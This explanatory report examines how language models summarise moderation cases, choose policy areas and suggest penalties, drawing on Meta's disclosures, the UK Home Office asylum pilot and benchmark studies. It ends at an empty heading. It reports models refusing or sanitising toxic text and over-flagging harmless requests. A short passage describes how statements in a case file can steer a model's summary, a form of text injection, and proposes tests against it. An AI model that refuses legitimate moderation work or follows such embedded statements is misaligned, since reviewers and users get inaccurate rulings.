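# Errors at scale when language models summarise moderation cases, recommend policy areas and suggest enforcement actions

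## How language models are used in moderation casework

Social networks, marketplaces and payment services publish rules about what their users may post and do. Content moderation means applying those rules to particular posts, messages and accounts. On large platforms, automated classifiers scan new material and flag or remove whatever resembles past violations. Human reviewers, many of whom work for contractors, judge what the classifiers leave unclear and what users report.

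In the past few years, some platforms have added large language models (LLMs) to their moderation systems. An LLM is trained on a large body of text and produces text in reply to instructions, which can include a platform's own rules. An older classifier returns a score for a fixed category such as hate speech, while an LLM can summarise a dispute, name the rule that applies, suggest a penalty and give reasons. It can therefore do clerical and legal-looking work that classifiers did not do. Both kinds of software are in use side by side, and many people who complain about wrongful bans blame "AI" without saying which kind was at fault, so their complaints are weak evidence about LLMs in particular.

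### One case from report to appeal

A case consists of the content or account under review, its context, any reports about it and its enforcement history. In an invented example, a teacher writes on a social network: "A colleague found this on her windscreen today: 'I know when you leave. You won't get home.' Nobody should have to put up with that for doing her job." Another user notices the threatening words and reports the post. The platform's rules, also invented, forbid threats of violence but let users quote a threat to condemn it, so the right outcome is to leave the post up and take no action.

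| Step | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Report or detection | The post, with a user's complaint or a classifier's score | A flag with a reason, here "violence" |
| Case file | The flag and the platform's records | The post, the thread around it, earlier reports, the teacher's enforcement history |
| Summary | The case file | A few sentences on what happened |
| Policy area | The summary or the full file, and the rules | One section of the rules, such as threats, or "no violation" |
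| Suggested action | The policy area, the severity, the enforcement history | A proposal to close the case, label or remove the post, add a strike, or suspend the account |
| Decision | The proposal and whatever else the decider opens | A ruling |
| Execution | The ruling | A post that stays up or disappears, with or without a strike |
| Notice | The ruling and its grounds | A message to the teacher, and perhaps to the user who reported her |
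| Appeal | The teacher's objection and the file | A confirmation or a reversal |

Platforms merge and reorder these steps. One call to an LLM can produce the summary, the policy area and the suggested action together, and plain spam may go from detection to execution without anyone opening a case file. Whatever the order, the description of the case shrinks from a whole thread to a few sentences, and then to the name of a rule. A strike also becomes part of the enforcement history in the teacher's next case.

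### Counting the errors

Removing the teacher's post would be a wrongful action, or false positive, meaning an enforcement action that the rules did not call for. If the person who wrote the note had posted it himself and the platform had left it up, that would have been a missed violation, or false negative.

Suppose users report 1,000 posts as threats in one day, and 100 of them really are threats. The platform removes 90 posts, of which 72 are threats and 18 are not. Precision, the share of actions taken that were correct, is 72 out of 90, or 80%. Recall, the share of all violations on which the platform acted, is 72 out of 100, or 72%, provided that users reported every threat. If another 100 threats went unreported, recall falls to 36%, and the platform could not tell from that day's reports. If the platform requires more certainty before removing posts, it will usually gain precision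 and lose recall, because it removes fewer posts by mistake but leaves more real threats up.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) provides a rare public figure for precision. In December 2024, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, was removing millions of pieces of content a day. Excluding its actions against large spam attacks, it estimated that one to two of every ten removals may have been mistakes, which puts precision between 80% and 90%. The estimate covers removals by every method Meta used, so it does not measure LLM precision.

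Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a later figure that looks far better but measures something else. It reports that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that users produced in one quarter. Meta calls this "enforcement precision", but the denominator is all content, nearly all of which nobody ever questioned. If users of the invented platform wrote 100,000 posts on the day in question, its 18 wrongful removals would be only 0.018% of posts, even though one removal in five was wrong. At Meta's size, a rate just under 0.1% would also mean nearly 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion pieces of content.

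### Where LLMs enter the operation

The most systematic map comes from Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a survey whose corresponding author works at Google. They divide the operation into four stages:

- **Label and feature generation.** LLMs write artificial examples of new kinds of abuse and label raw material, so that a team can train a classifier without waiting weeks for human labels.
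- **Detection.** Running a large model over every post costs too much and takes too long. Smaller models handle the bulk, and the LLM gets the grey area of sarcasm, cultural nuance and complicated harassment.
- **Review and appeals.** LLMs condense long evidence, such as video transcripts and comment threads, and draft explanations of decisions in the terms of the policy.
- **Auditing and governance.** LLMs generate attacks to probe the system for weak points, and analyse past decisions for bias against particular groups.

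Casework covers the review stage and the difficult end of detection. An LLM that receives only grey-area cases handles many posts like the teacher's, so its score on a test of ordinary content will overstate its accuracy in casework.

The labelling stage also affects casework, because the classifiers trained there pick which posts become cases. Kath and colleagues cite experiments in which chat models tuned on human feedback marked too much text as abusive, while models tuned only to follow instructions marked too little. A platform's choice of labelling model can therefore put too many or too few posts in its review queue.

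### Informing, recommending, acting

How an LLM's mistake affects a user depends on the steps between the model's output and any action on the user's account. Where the model has the smallest role, it gives a reviewer a summary, a score or marked passages, and the reviewer chooses the policy area and the action. *Enhancing Trust and Safety in Digital Payments* (Modwal, Kaushal and colleagues, 2024) describes a digital assistant of this kind, which helps human reviewers of suspected scams on Google Pay in India, and an LLM that classifies the scams.

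The model can also take a larger role by recommending a policy area and an enforcement action, which a person then accepts or changes. The teacher's case, for example, reaches the reviewer with "threats; remove; one strike" already filled in.

The platform can also act on the model's output automatically. By May 2025 Meta was using LLMs to take content out of its review queues when it was "highly confident" that the content broke no rule. No user loses a post this way, but a real threat that the LLM clears will never reach a reviewer who might have recognised it. The stakes are different for removals and bans, and Kath and colleagues judge that an LLM working from a prompt alone, without training for the task, is not robust enough for automated high-stakes decisions.

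Real systems mix these arrangements. Whatnot, a marketplace for live-streamed shopping, began using an LLM against scams in private messages in 2023. *LLM-Enhanced Trust and Safety Platform for E-commerce Content Moderation*, an entry in the software company ZenML's database of LLM deployments, describes the steps. Scammers on Whatnot open with harmless talk about a product or a giveaway and only later try to move the buyer off the platform, so a classifier that scores one message at a time detects few scams. Whatnot first selects accounts using ordinary signals such as account age and messaging pattern. It then gives the LLM each user's identifier and messages, the full exchange with senders and times, and a description of known scam patterns. The LLM returns a scam likelihood between 0 and 1 and a written explanation.

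The number then goes to a rule engine, a program that checks fixed conditions. One sample condition requires a likelihood above 0.6 and a new account that sends many messages and has few orders. If the conditions hold, Whatnot automatically disables some of the account's features temporarily and alerts its operations team. Reviewers on that team receive both the number and the model's explanation, and investigate before deciding what happens to the account.

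ZenML also lists three possible outcomes in the same system: close the case when confidence is high that there is no violation, act when confidence is high that there is one, and otherwise escalate to a person. ZenML does not explain how the "act" outcome fits with a person taking every final decision. Whatnot claims to detect over 95% of scam attempts within minutes, at 96% precision. As ZenML points out, nobody outside the company has validated those figures, and Whatnot does not disclose how many attempts there were.

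### When approval becomes routine

The arrangement in which a person approves a recommendation is the least stable of these. Suppose that a reviewer must clear 400 cases in an eight-hour shift, which leaves 72 seconds for each. Accepting the recommendation takes one click, while changing it means picking another policy area and typing a reason. In the first weeks the reviewer opens every thread and agrees with the recommendation nearly every time. Opening the thread starts to look like wasted effort, and skipping it makes the daily target easier to meet. When the teacher's post arrives, the reviewer glances at the quoted words, which are indeed a threat, and accepts the recommendation. The workload alone would cause this, and automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even against the evidence before them, makes it worse.

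When reviewers approve a model's suggestions without checking them, the platform is in effect enforcing the model's output automatically, with a delay of about a minute. The log still holds a reviewer's name for each removal, and the platform can truthfully report that a person approved it. A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers aren't checking, because a model that is right 97 times in 100 should get about 97 approvals. The evidence that matters is whether reviewers changed the other three suggestions.

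Managers can also remove the reviewer approval step openly. If reviewers change almost nothing, paying them can seem wasteful, and removing the step can look like a minor simplification. Meta (2026) has said it will deploy its newer AI systems on the condition that they "consistently perform better than our current methods". That test is reasonable if reviewers currently read the case files, but it is much easier to pass if they have stopped reading them.

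### Why platforms want this

The most obvious reason to use language models in moderation casework is the volume of content. No workforce could read hundreds of billions of items a quarter, and even the small fraction that becomes casework arrives faster than people can review it carefully.

Human review is also uneven. Reviewers struggle with the number of cases and with complicated guidelines that two people may apply differently. Kath and colleagues report that the more capable LLMs often outperform crowd workers in consistency, "if not always in accuracy". However, the same survey describes work in which one model rated the same implicitly abusive sentence harmful under one prompt wording and neutral under another. A platform that always uses the same wording gets uniform answers, but the model may then misjudge quoted threats every time.

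LLMs also let teams change moderation rules more quickly. To teach an older classifier a new rule, a team has to collect examples and retrain it. With Llama Guard, Meta's family of LLMs for moderation, an administrator can write the new rule into the prompt, as Kath and colleagues explain. At Whatnot, policy experts and operations staff can improve the LLM systems without needing an engineer for every change, according to another entry by ZenML. LLMs can also extend language coverage. Meta says its newer systems work in the languages of 98% of people online, while its earlier coverage was around 80 languages.

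Meta wants to hand some tasks over to AI systems, including repetitive reviews of graphic content, which would spare human reviewers some of the violence and abuse they look at every day. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, the body that Meta set up to review its content decisions, count this among the potential benefits in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues). They also hope for fewer wrongful removals, better explanations to users and better moderation in neglected languages. But they write that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and they want Meta, as a condition, to publish its test results and accept independent oversight whether people or machines do the moderating.

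Cost is the reason on which accounts conflict, and the conflict concerns Meta.

### How far Meta has gone

In May 2025 Meta was already using LLMs to clear queues and described their use beyond that as a promising test. Later that year, in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, it announced a transition over the next few years to "enhanced" LLMs, with less human review wherever automation was easy. In March 2026 it went further, saying it would rely less on outside vendors and give AI systems the repetitive graphic reviews, along with areas such as drug sales and scams where offenders keep changing tactics. People would continue to play "a key role" in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement, but Meta did not promise that a person would decide each one. Meta used only the term "advanced AI systems" in the announcement; Bloomberg Law's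 *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) identified the tools under test as built on LLMs.

In June 2026 the Financial Times reported a much faster pace. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), LLMs had already replaced half of all human review requests at Meta, and the company planned for AI to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain content types by the end of the year. 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes the story to four people familiar with the matter, places the replacement in 2026 and adds that people usually handle users' appeals. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the same replacement to 2025. If The Decoder is right, half the requests had moved to LLMs before Meta announced its plan in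 March.

The figure of one half is also less informative than it looks, because none of these sources defines a "request" or explains how the LLMs resolved them. Clearing a harmless post and closing an account could each count as one replaced request, though mistakenly closing an account would harm the user far more.

The newspaper's sources put the savings at billions of dollars a year and linked the change to Meta's spending on AI. Meta denies that motive and says the reason is quality, citing internal tests in which LLMs made fewer errors than people. According to heise online, Meta also rejects insiders' complaints that the rollout was too quick, that the models still blocked or hid harmless content and that the company lacked adequate measures of performance. Meta had also told staff to move moderation from Google's Gemini to its own new model, Muse Spark. Error rates measured on the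 old model need to be measured again on the new one after such a switch, even if reviewers' screens look the same.

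## Errors in case summaries

An LLM that summarises a case receives the file and an instruction, such as "describe what happened in three sentences", then produces new text piece by piece. It often reuses the file's words, but it does not simply copy selected sentences. According to the immigration-law website EIN, lawyers who examined the UK Home Office's asylum tools in March 2026 said the important point was that the tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider".

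Every sentence in a case summary is a new claim that can be wrong, and a three-sentence limit means leaving out most of a long file. Even a small change can mislead a reviewer. For example, if a teacher's post quotes a threat in order to condemn it, a summary that omits the condemnation could lead the reviewer to think the teacher made the threat.

| Error | A sentence from a faulty summary | What went wrong |
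|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | "The user has threatened this colleague before." | Nothing in the file supports it |
| Omitted context | "The post contains the words 'I know when you leave. You won't get home.'" | The teacher's condemnation is missing |
| Lost attribution | "The user warns a colleague that she won't get home." | A quotation has become the teacher's own statement |
| Softened wording | "The post mentions an unpleasant note about a journey home." | The threat has disappeared |
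| Mistranslation | "The note reads: 'You'll be home late.'" | A threat in another language has become a remark about time |
| Confused speakers | "A colleague posted a note that the teacher had left on her windscreen." | The poster and the author of the threat have changed places |
| Wrong order | "The teacher posted about a colleague, who then received a threat." | The post seems to have provoked the threat that it reports |

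Several of these sentences could lead the platform to remove the teacher's post and give her a strike. Softening and mistranslation are more dangerous when a threat is real, because either error could lead the platform to leave the threat up.

Direct evidence on errors in moderation summaries is limited. Kath and colleagues describe the review stage but give no error rate for summaries of evidence or users' appeals. The closest measurements come from summaries of conversations, care records and asylum interviews.

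### How often conversations go wrong

*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) counted errors in summaries of 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant, each four to 20 turns long. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, was instructed to summarise each conversation faithfully and concisely. Two annotators checked every summary for ten kinds of error, and the researchers settled any disagreements.

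The researchers found at least one "hallucination" in 70.3% of the summaries. The word usually means invented content, but they also used it for swapped speakers, reversed turns, details linked to the wrong thing and changes of meaning. 29.7% of the summaries left out at least one whole turn of the conversation. In 20.8%, the model presented a speaker's claim as fact, an error the researchers call viewpoint distortion. They consider it tolerable when little is at stake but a real problem when, for example, a bank's customer disputes something with an agent. A moderation case resembles the bank dispute because much of the file consists of one person's claims about another.

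The 70.3% figure probably overstates the risk that a summary error would change a ruling. The annotators were fairly strict about changes of meaning, and even a small mistake in summarising a recipe would count. Most types of error also affected only one sentence of a summary on average. However, errors may be more common in harassment threads, where dozens of accounts can quote and mock one another, than in these conversations, which had two speakers with the fixed names "Human" and "Assistant".

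Missed turns came mostly from the middle of the conversation, and invented material clustered at the end of the summary, where the model tended to add a closing comment. If moderation summaries follow the same pattern, they are more likely to leave out a retraction or an "only joking" halfway down a thread than the insult at the start.

### Why an omission is harder to notice

Suppose the summary of the teacher's case falsely states that she has two earlier strikes for threats. Because the error is written in the summary, a reviewer who doubts it knows to check her enforcement history, and will find no strikes there.

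Suppose the summary reads: "The user posted 'I know when you leave. You won't get home.'" Each word is accurate, and a reviewer who checks the post will find the quotation there. But the summary omits the teacher's introduction and her comment that nobody should have to put up with this. Nothing in the summary shows that they exist, so the reviewer can discover them only by reading the whole post, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

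*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) shows that omissions of this kind can follow a pattern. Rickman took social workers' descriptions of 617 older people in London and made a second version of each, changing only the person's gender. Four models summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. Llama 3 and Google's Gemma dated from 2024, and two older models served as benchmarks.

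Llama 3 treated men and women alike on every measure, but Gemma's summaries of the male versions contained about 5% more words for physical health problems and 8% more for mental health problems. Gemma used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women. In one pair of summaries, it wrote that the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" and that the woman, whose record was otherwise identical, had "subsequent health complications".

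Rickman then checked whether Gemma had invented illnesses in the men's summaries or omitted real ones from the women's. He searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found 18 instances where the term was absent from the original record, roughly one for every 1,600 summaries. The gap therefore came mainly from illnesses left out of the women's summaries. A caseworker who compared the woman's summary with her record would find no false statement and have no reason to suspect that a man's summary would have been more specific.

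The study has limits as a guide to moderation. The models were small, the records were at most 500 words long, and Rickman did not test whether anyone received less care as a result. But a platform could copy his method without first asking experts to label the right outcome. Its staff could change the name, gender or nationality in a set of case files and compare the summaries. They would need to repeat the test for each model, since two models released in the same year gave opposite results.

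### Sanitised wording

LLM developers train their models to avoid producing hateful or obscene text, which makes it harder for the models to describe such text accurately.

Kath and colleagues report that models frequently sanitise toxic expressions when explaining them, citing *LLM-based Semantic Augmentation for Harmful Content Detection* (Meguellati, Zeghina and colleagues, 2025). The purpose of that study was to have LLMs clean up and explain posts so that smaller classifiers could learn from the explanations. The method worked with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama 3.1 on memes that use persuasion techniques. On toxic Wikipedia comments and hateful memes, simple prompts often produced a refusal or a paraphrase without the explicit words.

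One example is a meme that jokes about a talking Muslim doll whose string nobody dares to pull. GPT-4o's explanation correctly says that the meme portrays Muslims as threatening, but it omits the swearing and paraphrases the punchline. A reviewer who received only this explanation couldn't check it against the original wording. The explanation could have sounded just as reasonable if the model had misread the joke.

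Meguellati and colleagues also report that models frequently sanitise offensive wording, but they give examples rather than a count. The behaviour is therefore well established, but its rate is unknown. The models they tested date from 2024. Careful prompts could get GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 to keep offensive wording, but Sonnet 3.5 remained restrictive.

A refusal causes less confusion than a softened summary, because a reviewer can see that the summary is missing. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) reports that a small Llama model, when asked whether a text was toxic and why, answered only that it could not generate toxic text. A softened summary looks complete, so if a model turns "You won't get home" into "a hostile remark", the reviewer may choose a milder policy area without learning that there was a threat.

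### Summaries in asylum casework

The UK Home Office has tested an LLM tool that summarises asylum interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. The work resembles moderation because officials apply rules to individual cases, the files are long, and a mistake can badly hurt the person concerned. The tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a page by Open Rights Group, a campaign group that opposes how the Home Office uses the tool.

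The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week pilots in 2024. Sixty decision-makers used the AI tool in the first and 45 in the second, and each pilot had a comparison group of 15. Users reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%.

Technical specialists checked every summary for accuracy before it reached a decision-maker. They withdrew 9% for being inaccurate or lacking information. The evaluation does not report how many summaries they checked, or separate invented details from omissions. Among users of the summaries that passed, 23% were not fully confident in them. If that figure comes from the survey that 26 users answered, it represents six people.

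The Home Office found no effect on the quality of decisions, but that result is reassuring only for summaries that specialists have already screened. Nobody tested what decision-makers would have done with the faulty 9%, which is what a platform needs to know if it sends summaries straight to its reviewers. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) argues that omissions may affect outcomes in ways that are "neither transparent nor predictable", and raises the question of how errors are distributed by nationality and language. The pilot was too small to show this. It found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, and had too few cases to test every other characteristic.

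The tool went into operation on 27 April 2026. A member of parliament had asked how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), the minister, Alex Norris, said that decision-makers must read all the evidence before they decide, and that arrangements for evaluating the tool were still "being set out". He did not say whether specialists would check each summary in advance, as they had in the pilot.

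People make many errors in the same work. The Asylum Information Database's *Regular procedure* reports that only 52% of asylum decisions in 2024 met the Home Office's own standards, and that the National Audit Office found significant or more serious errors in 42% of decisions sampled in the year to May 2025. Those figures describe whole decisions, so they cannot be compared directly with a 9% fault rate in summaries. But a tired official reading a 50-page transcript also overlooks things. A fair trial would count what people miss when they read without a summary, and the Home Office did not report one.

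### What benchmarks of current models measure

More recent figures come from leaderboards that measure faithfulness, or how far a model's text stays within what its source supports. Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from documents, has models summarise a set of articles and reports the share of summaries with unsupported content. In March 2026, that share was 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026), a second-hand source from the blog Intelligibberish.

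*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes a second test built by Vectara's researchers. It uses an LLM judge, given examples of hallucinations that people have marked, and covers question answering and descriptions of data as well as summaries. Their *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5 72B. GPT-4o, the model family behind the asylum tool, had a rate of 15.85%, so changing the model alone can more than halve the rate.

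Llama 3.3 70B scored 16.44% on that test, but it produced at least one hallucination in 70.3% of the summaries that Ramnath and colleagues examined. Those summaries covered different material, and human annotators with a long list of error types found more errors than an automated judge that looked for unsupported statements. A platform therefore cannot assume that a leaderboard rate will hold for harassment threads.

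These rates also don't measure omissions or refusals, both of which matter in moderation. A summary that omits the teacher's condemnation would pass because it contains no unsupported statement. Vectara excludes articles that a model refused to summarise, so its rates don't reflect the refusals that hateful material causes.

### Text by people with an interest in the outcome

The people whose words fill a case file often care how a model will summarise it, while journalists rarely care how one will summarise their articles. The user who reported the teacher wants her post removed, the teacher wants it restored, and a competitor who reports a marketplace seller may want the seller's account closed. The model receives their statements and the platform's instructions as one run of text, and it has no fully dependable way to separate the instructions it should follow from the statements it should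 only describe. Text in the file can therefore steer the summary towards one side's version of events.

The wording of a case can mislead a model even when nobody is trying to trick it. The viewpoint distortions that Ramnath and colleagues found tended to come at the beginning of a summary, often because the person had opened the conversation by explaining why they were asking and the model had repeated the explanation as fact. Users' reports open in the same way. If someone who dislikes a teacher writes "She has been threatening staff for weeks", the summary could open with that claim without saying who made it. Kath and colleagues cite work in which an apology in a text led an LLM judge to rate the text as safer than it was. Appeals often contain apologies, and even a sincere one should not change how the summary describes the original post.

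Some people will also tailor their statements to the model. A platform can limit the damage by summarising the disputed content separately from the statements about it, and by labelling each statement with its author's role in the case. It can also test the summariser on pairs of files that differ only in what the interested party wrote. If the two summaries describe the post differently, the party's statement has improperly influenced the description.

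### Three remedies and their limits

If every sentence in the summary links to the passage behind it, a reviewer can check a claim in seconds. Ordinary software can also confirm that quoted words appear in the file. The asylum tool had no such links because its designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. Some users told the Home Office that they saved little time as a result, and only 42% of those surveyed felt the summary gave them the right amount of information.

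A second Home Office tool, which searches policy documents on asylum seekers' home countries, did supply references. Users said it gave enough information and references for 82% of queries, and only 5% of those surveyed were not confident in its accuracy. The two tools did different jobs for different people, so the references may not explain the gap between 5% and 23%. Confidence is also a poor measure of accuracy, since a reviewer may trust a link without opening it.

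Links are most helpful for catching invented details, statements attributed to the wrong speaker, and claims reported without saying who made them. They do little for omissions, because a missing sentence has no link. They can also reinforce the error in the teacher's case, where a reviewer who clicks on "threat" sees "You won't get home" highlighted, which seems to confirm the summary. The link needs to show the passage together with the sentences around it.

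A platform can require the model to fill in a form instead of writing a free summary. The form would record the exact words at issue, who wrote them, who posted them, whether the poster was quoting, and what the poster said about them. The main advantage is that some omissions become visible, because the model must answer questions that a free summary could skip. If it enters "quoting: no" for a teacher's post that quotes someone else, a reviewer can check that claim and find the error. The form should also allow "not stated", or the model may invent an answer.

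Meguellati and colleagues provide some support for including a field that preserves the post's wording. They asked Llama 3.1 to list "triggers", meaning a post's main themes and offensive phrases. On hateful memes, a classifier scored 27.3 on F1, a measure out of 100 that combines precision and recall, when it used the explanations, and 38.0 when it used the triggers. However, the lists could also include labels such as "Islamophobia", so part of the gain may come from the LLM's own judgement of the meme. The experiment also tested only a small classifier, and a human reviewer might benefit more or less.

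In a study of persuasive memes, Meguellati and colleagues compared classifiers that saw the meme's text, an LLM's explanation, or both. Performance fell sharply when the classifiers saw only explanations from Sonnet 3.5 or Llama 3.1. With only GPT-4o's explanations, they scored 56.1 on a version of F1, about the same as the 55.8 they scored with only the text. With both, they scored 58.7, so even good explanations worked better alongside the original text than in place of it.

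Reviewers with a daily target have reason not to read a long file, even when the original is on the screen. A second LLM could compare the file with the summary and point out what is missing. Ramnath and colleagues tested this using balanced accuracy, which averages a checker's success on faulty and sound examples, so guessing scores about 50%. GPT-5 scored 83% at finding missed turns. It scored only 55% at spotting changed meanings, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 52%. Such a checker might notice that half a thread was missing, but it would be almost no help in detecting that the summary had softened a threat.

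The platform can leave out summaries of short posts. The teacher's post is 29 words long, about the length of the summary that would replace it. The reviewer could read the post itself, and an LLM could still summarise the replies, the earlier reports and the teacher's enforcement history.

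## Errors in choosing the policy area

An LLM can choose the wrong policy area even when it works from an accurate summary. It might label the teacher's post "threats" when the right answer is "no violation", or file someone else's real threat under "harassment". Many tests measure only whether an LLM can tell if a post is acceptable, so they would not count the harassment label as a mistake.

### From rulebook to prompt

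Policy staff can avoid the labelling that an older classifier needs by putting the rule text straight into an LLM's prompt. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) examines this approach. One drawback is that a badly worded sentence in the prompt affects every case, whereas one annotator's misunderstanding has less effect among thousands of labels.

A typical prompt contains an instruction to sort the content, a list of policy areas with descriptions, and the case itself. An entry on the invented platform's list might be "Threats: statements that someone will physically harm a person. Quoting a threat to condemn it is allowed." The LLM gives each possible answer a probability based on the whole prompt, and software can restrict the answers to the names on the list. The model may not check a rule's conditions one by one unless the prompt or its training makes it work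 in steps.

Some models check one rule at a time. ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, takes a post and a single rule and returns the probability that the post breaks that rule (Chance and Chang, 2026, *Policy Over Purpose*). A platform can run it once for each rule and may find several violations or none.

### Why the model picks the wrong rule

When a post fits two policy areas and the rulebook does not say which takes priority, the model's choice may depend on the order in which the prompt lists them. Suppose the man who left the note on the windscreen posts its words himself: "I know when you leave. You won't get home." The post is a threat, but it also fits a rule against harassment. *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification* (Willner and Chakrabarti, 2024) compares the policy areas in a prompt to a series of sieves, where content that fits an early category never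 reaches the later ones. Willner had run a safety team at OpenAI and Chakrabarti had run one at Facebook, and they were writing from experience and informal experiments.

Models can lose exceptions that sit far from the rule they modify. Palla and colleagues cite earlier research in which models did worse when the input was longer or the relevant passage was in a different position. A platform can also lose exceptions while preparing the prompt. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, includes a prompt for having an LLM turn a policy document into numbered rules about what users must not do. This works for writing test cases, which is the benchmark's purpose, but a platform that built its moderation prompt this way could end up with "do not threaten violence" and no exception for quoting a threat.

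Terms that seem obvious to policy staff may need a definition. Willner and Chakrabarti found that without a list of protected groups, a model applying a hate speech rule might leave out gender or add hobbyists. The teacher's case depends on the definition of "condemn". She writes that nobody should have to put up with this but never that threats are wrong, and the prompt would need to specify whether that is enough.

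The rule text in the prompt can also go out of date. If the platform adds its exception for quoted threats to the public rules but doesn't update the prompt, the LLM will keep applying the old rule. The model's training can have a similar effect even when the prompt is current. In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models the same comments under four sets of rules. The rules for an esports chat allowed general insults, and those for shopping reviews banned them. GPT-4.1's precision was 0.72 under the shopping rules and 0.51 under the esports rules. Dong and colleagues suggest that the model reacted to offensive words instead of following the rule.

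Part of that drop probably comes from the mix of violations in the test set. General insults were the most common, so a model that flagged every rude comment would be right more often under the shopping rules. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) points out that a platform's prompt ranks below the instructions of the company that developed the model, which is another reason to expect conflict between the platform's rules and the model's usual behaviour.

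A prompt that allows only one label causes errors when a post breaks several rules. Dong and colleagues built a separate test in which 81% of the violating posts broke more than one rule, and asked models to list every violation. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score was 0.79 when all labels were pooled, but 0.54 when each category counted equally, because it did much worse on rare categories such as drug abuse. If it could give only one label, it would probably name the common violation and omit the rare one, which may be more serious. A single-label prompt may also lack an "unclear" option, so the model has to choose a rule even when the case file contains too little information.

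The model sometimes chooses the wrong policy area because it never received the deciding fact. The teacher's condemnation may be missing because the summary dropped it, or because the platform sent only the sentence that the other user reported. The model may also need the rest of the thread. "You won't get home" reads as a threat on its own, but it could be a joke between friends about a cancelled train. Improving the rule text won't correct these errors, because the fact would still be missing from the case.

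### When the post breaks a different rule

It may seem harmless to choose the wrong policy area when a post deserves removal anyway. The man's post shows why it isn't. Suppose the invented platform defines harassment as repeated, unwanted contact, and handles the two areas like this:

| | Under "threats" | Under "harassment" |
|---|---|---|
| Queue | Review within an hour | Review within three days |
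| Reviewer's expertise | Judging danger and contacting the police | Judging insults and unwanted contact |
| Penalty | Removal and suspension | Removal and one strike |
| Notice | "You threatened to harm someone" | "You repeatedly contacted someone against their wishes" |
| Question on appeal | Was this a threat? | Was the contact repeated and unwanted? |

With the harassment label, the threat stays up longer and reaches a reviewer who may not know how to alert the police. When the platform removes it, the man can appeal and truthfully say that he posted only once. A reviewer who checks the post only against the harassment rule has to agree, and puts the threat back up. If he does not appeal, his enforcement history will show a strike for harassment, and the reviewer of his next case will not learn that he has threatened someone.

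Ordinary recall doesn't measure errors in choosing the policy area. If an LLM flags 90 of 100 violating posts but chooses the right policy area for only 70 of those, its recall is still 90%, even though 20 of the flagged posts go to the wrong queue.

*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) scores whether models choose the exact rule as well as whether they get the yes-or-no decision right, using the rules of Reddit communities and a set of 41 hate speech policies. One model, Laya, often detected a problem but chose the wrong policy. A platform could use such a model to decide which posts a reviewer should see, but its policy labels should not determine the penalty.

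### Sensitivity to wording

Palla and colleagues at Spotify tested how much the wording of a prompt affects accuracy. They used 2,115 texts in which users of a music platform asked for playlists, each with a moderator's label such as hate, self-harm or "not violating". GPT-4o-mini classified the texts using several versions of the same policies. It was most accurate with the version that had bullet points and sections, and least accurate with the wordy version.

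Their most important result is that two versions of a prompt with almost the same accuracy gave different answers for some of the same texts. A version with altered punctuation was right 78.90% of the time and a concise version 78.97%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Suppose two prompts each make 210 mistakes in 1,000 cases, and 150 of those mistakes are on the same cases. Each prompt then makes 60 mistakes that the other avoids, so switching prompts changes whether the ruling is correct for 120 users, while accuracy stays the same.

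Larger models were less sensitive in these tests, but the effect remained. Even among the most capable models, two versions with nearly equal overall accuracy differed by around five points in their accuracy on hate speech.

*Safety-Flag* (2026) reports much larger swings in small open models. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 97% of the harmless items in XSTest, a benchmark of innocent requests that sound dangerous. Rewording the policy cut this rate to 49%. Swapping only the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" cut it from 97% to 33%. On another benchmark, the same swap made Gemma 2 9B go from flagging too much to missing 46% of violations. Qwen2.5 7B changed far less on XSTest, so a platform needs to test its own model instead of assuming a typical level of sensitivity.

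Results for newer models are somewhat encouraging. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 increasingly detailed policies and found that their decisions never changed on 95% and 96% of random posts. However, most random posts are harmless under any wording of the policy. If a model flags only a few posts in every hundred, changes to 4% or 5% of decisions could affect a large share of the posts it flags. Casework also consists mainly of disputed posts, on which decisions are harder to keep stable.

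The results can change even if the platform does not change its prompt. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked chatbot refusals and OpenAI's moderation service and found changes over time that the companies had not documented. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was a policy change, some other update or random variation. A platform that rents its model from a developer has the same difficulty, so it needs to rerun its tests regularly as well as after each edit to the prompt.

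### Disagreement between models

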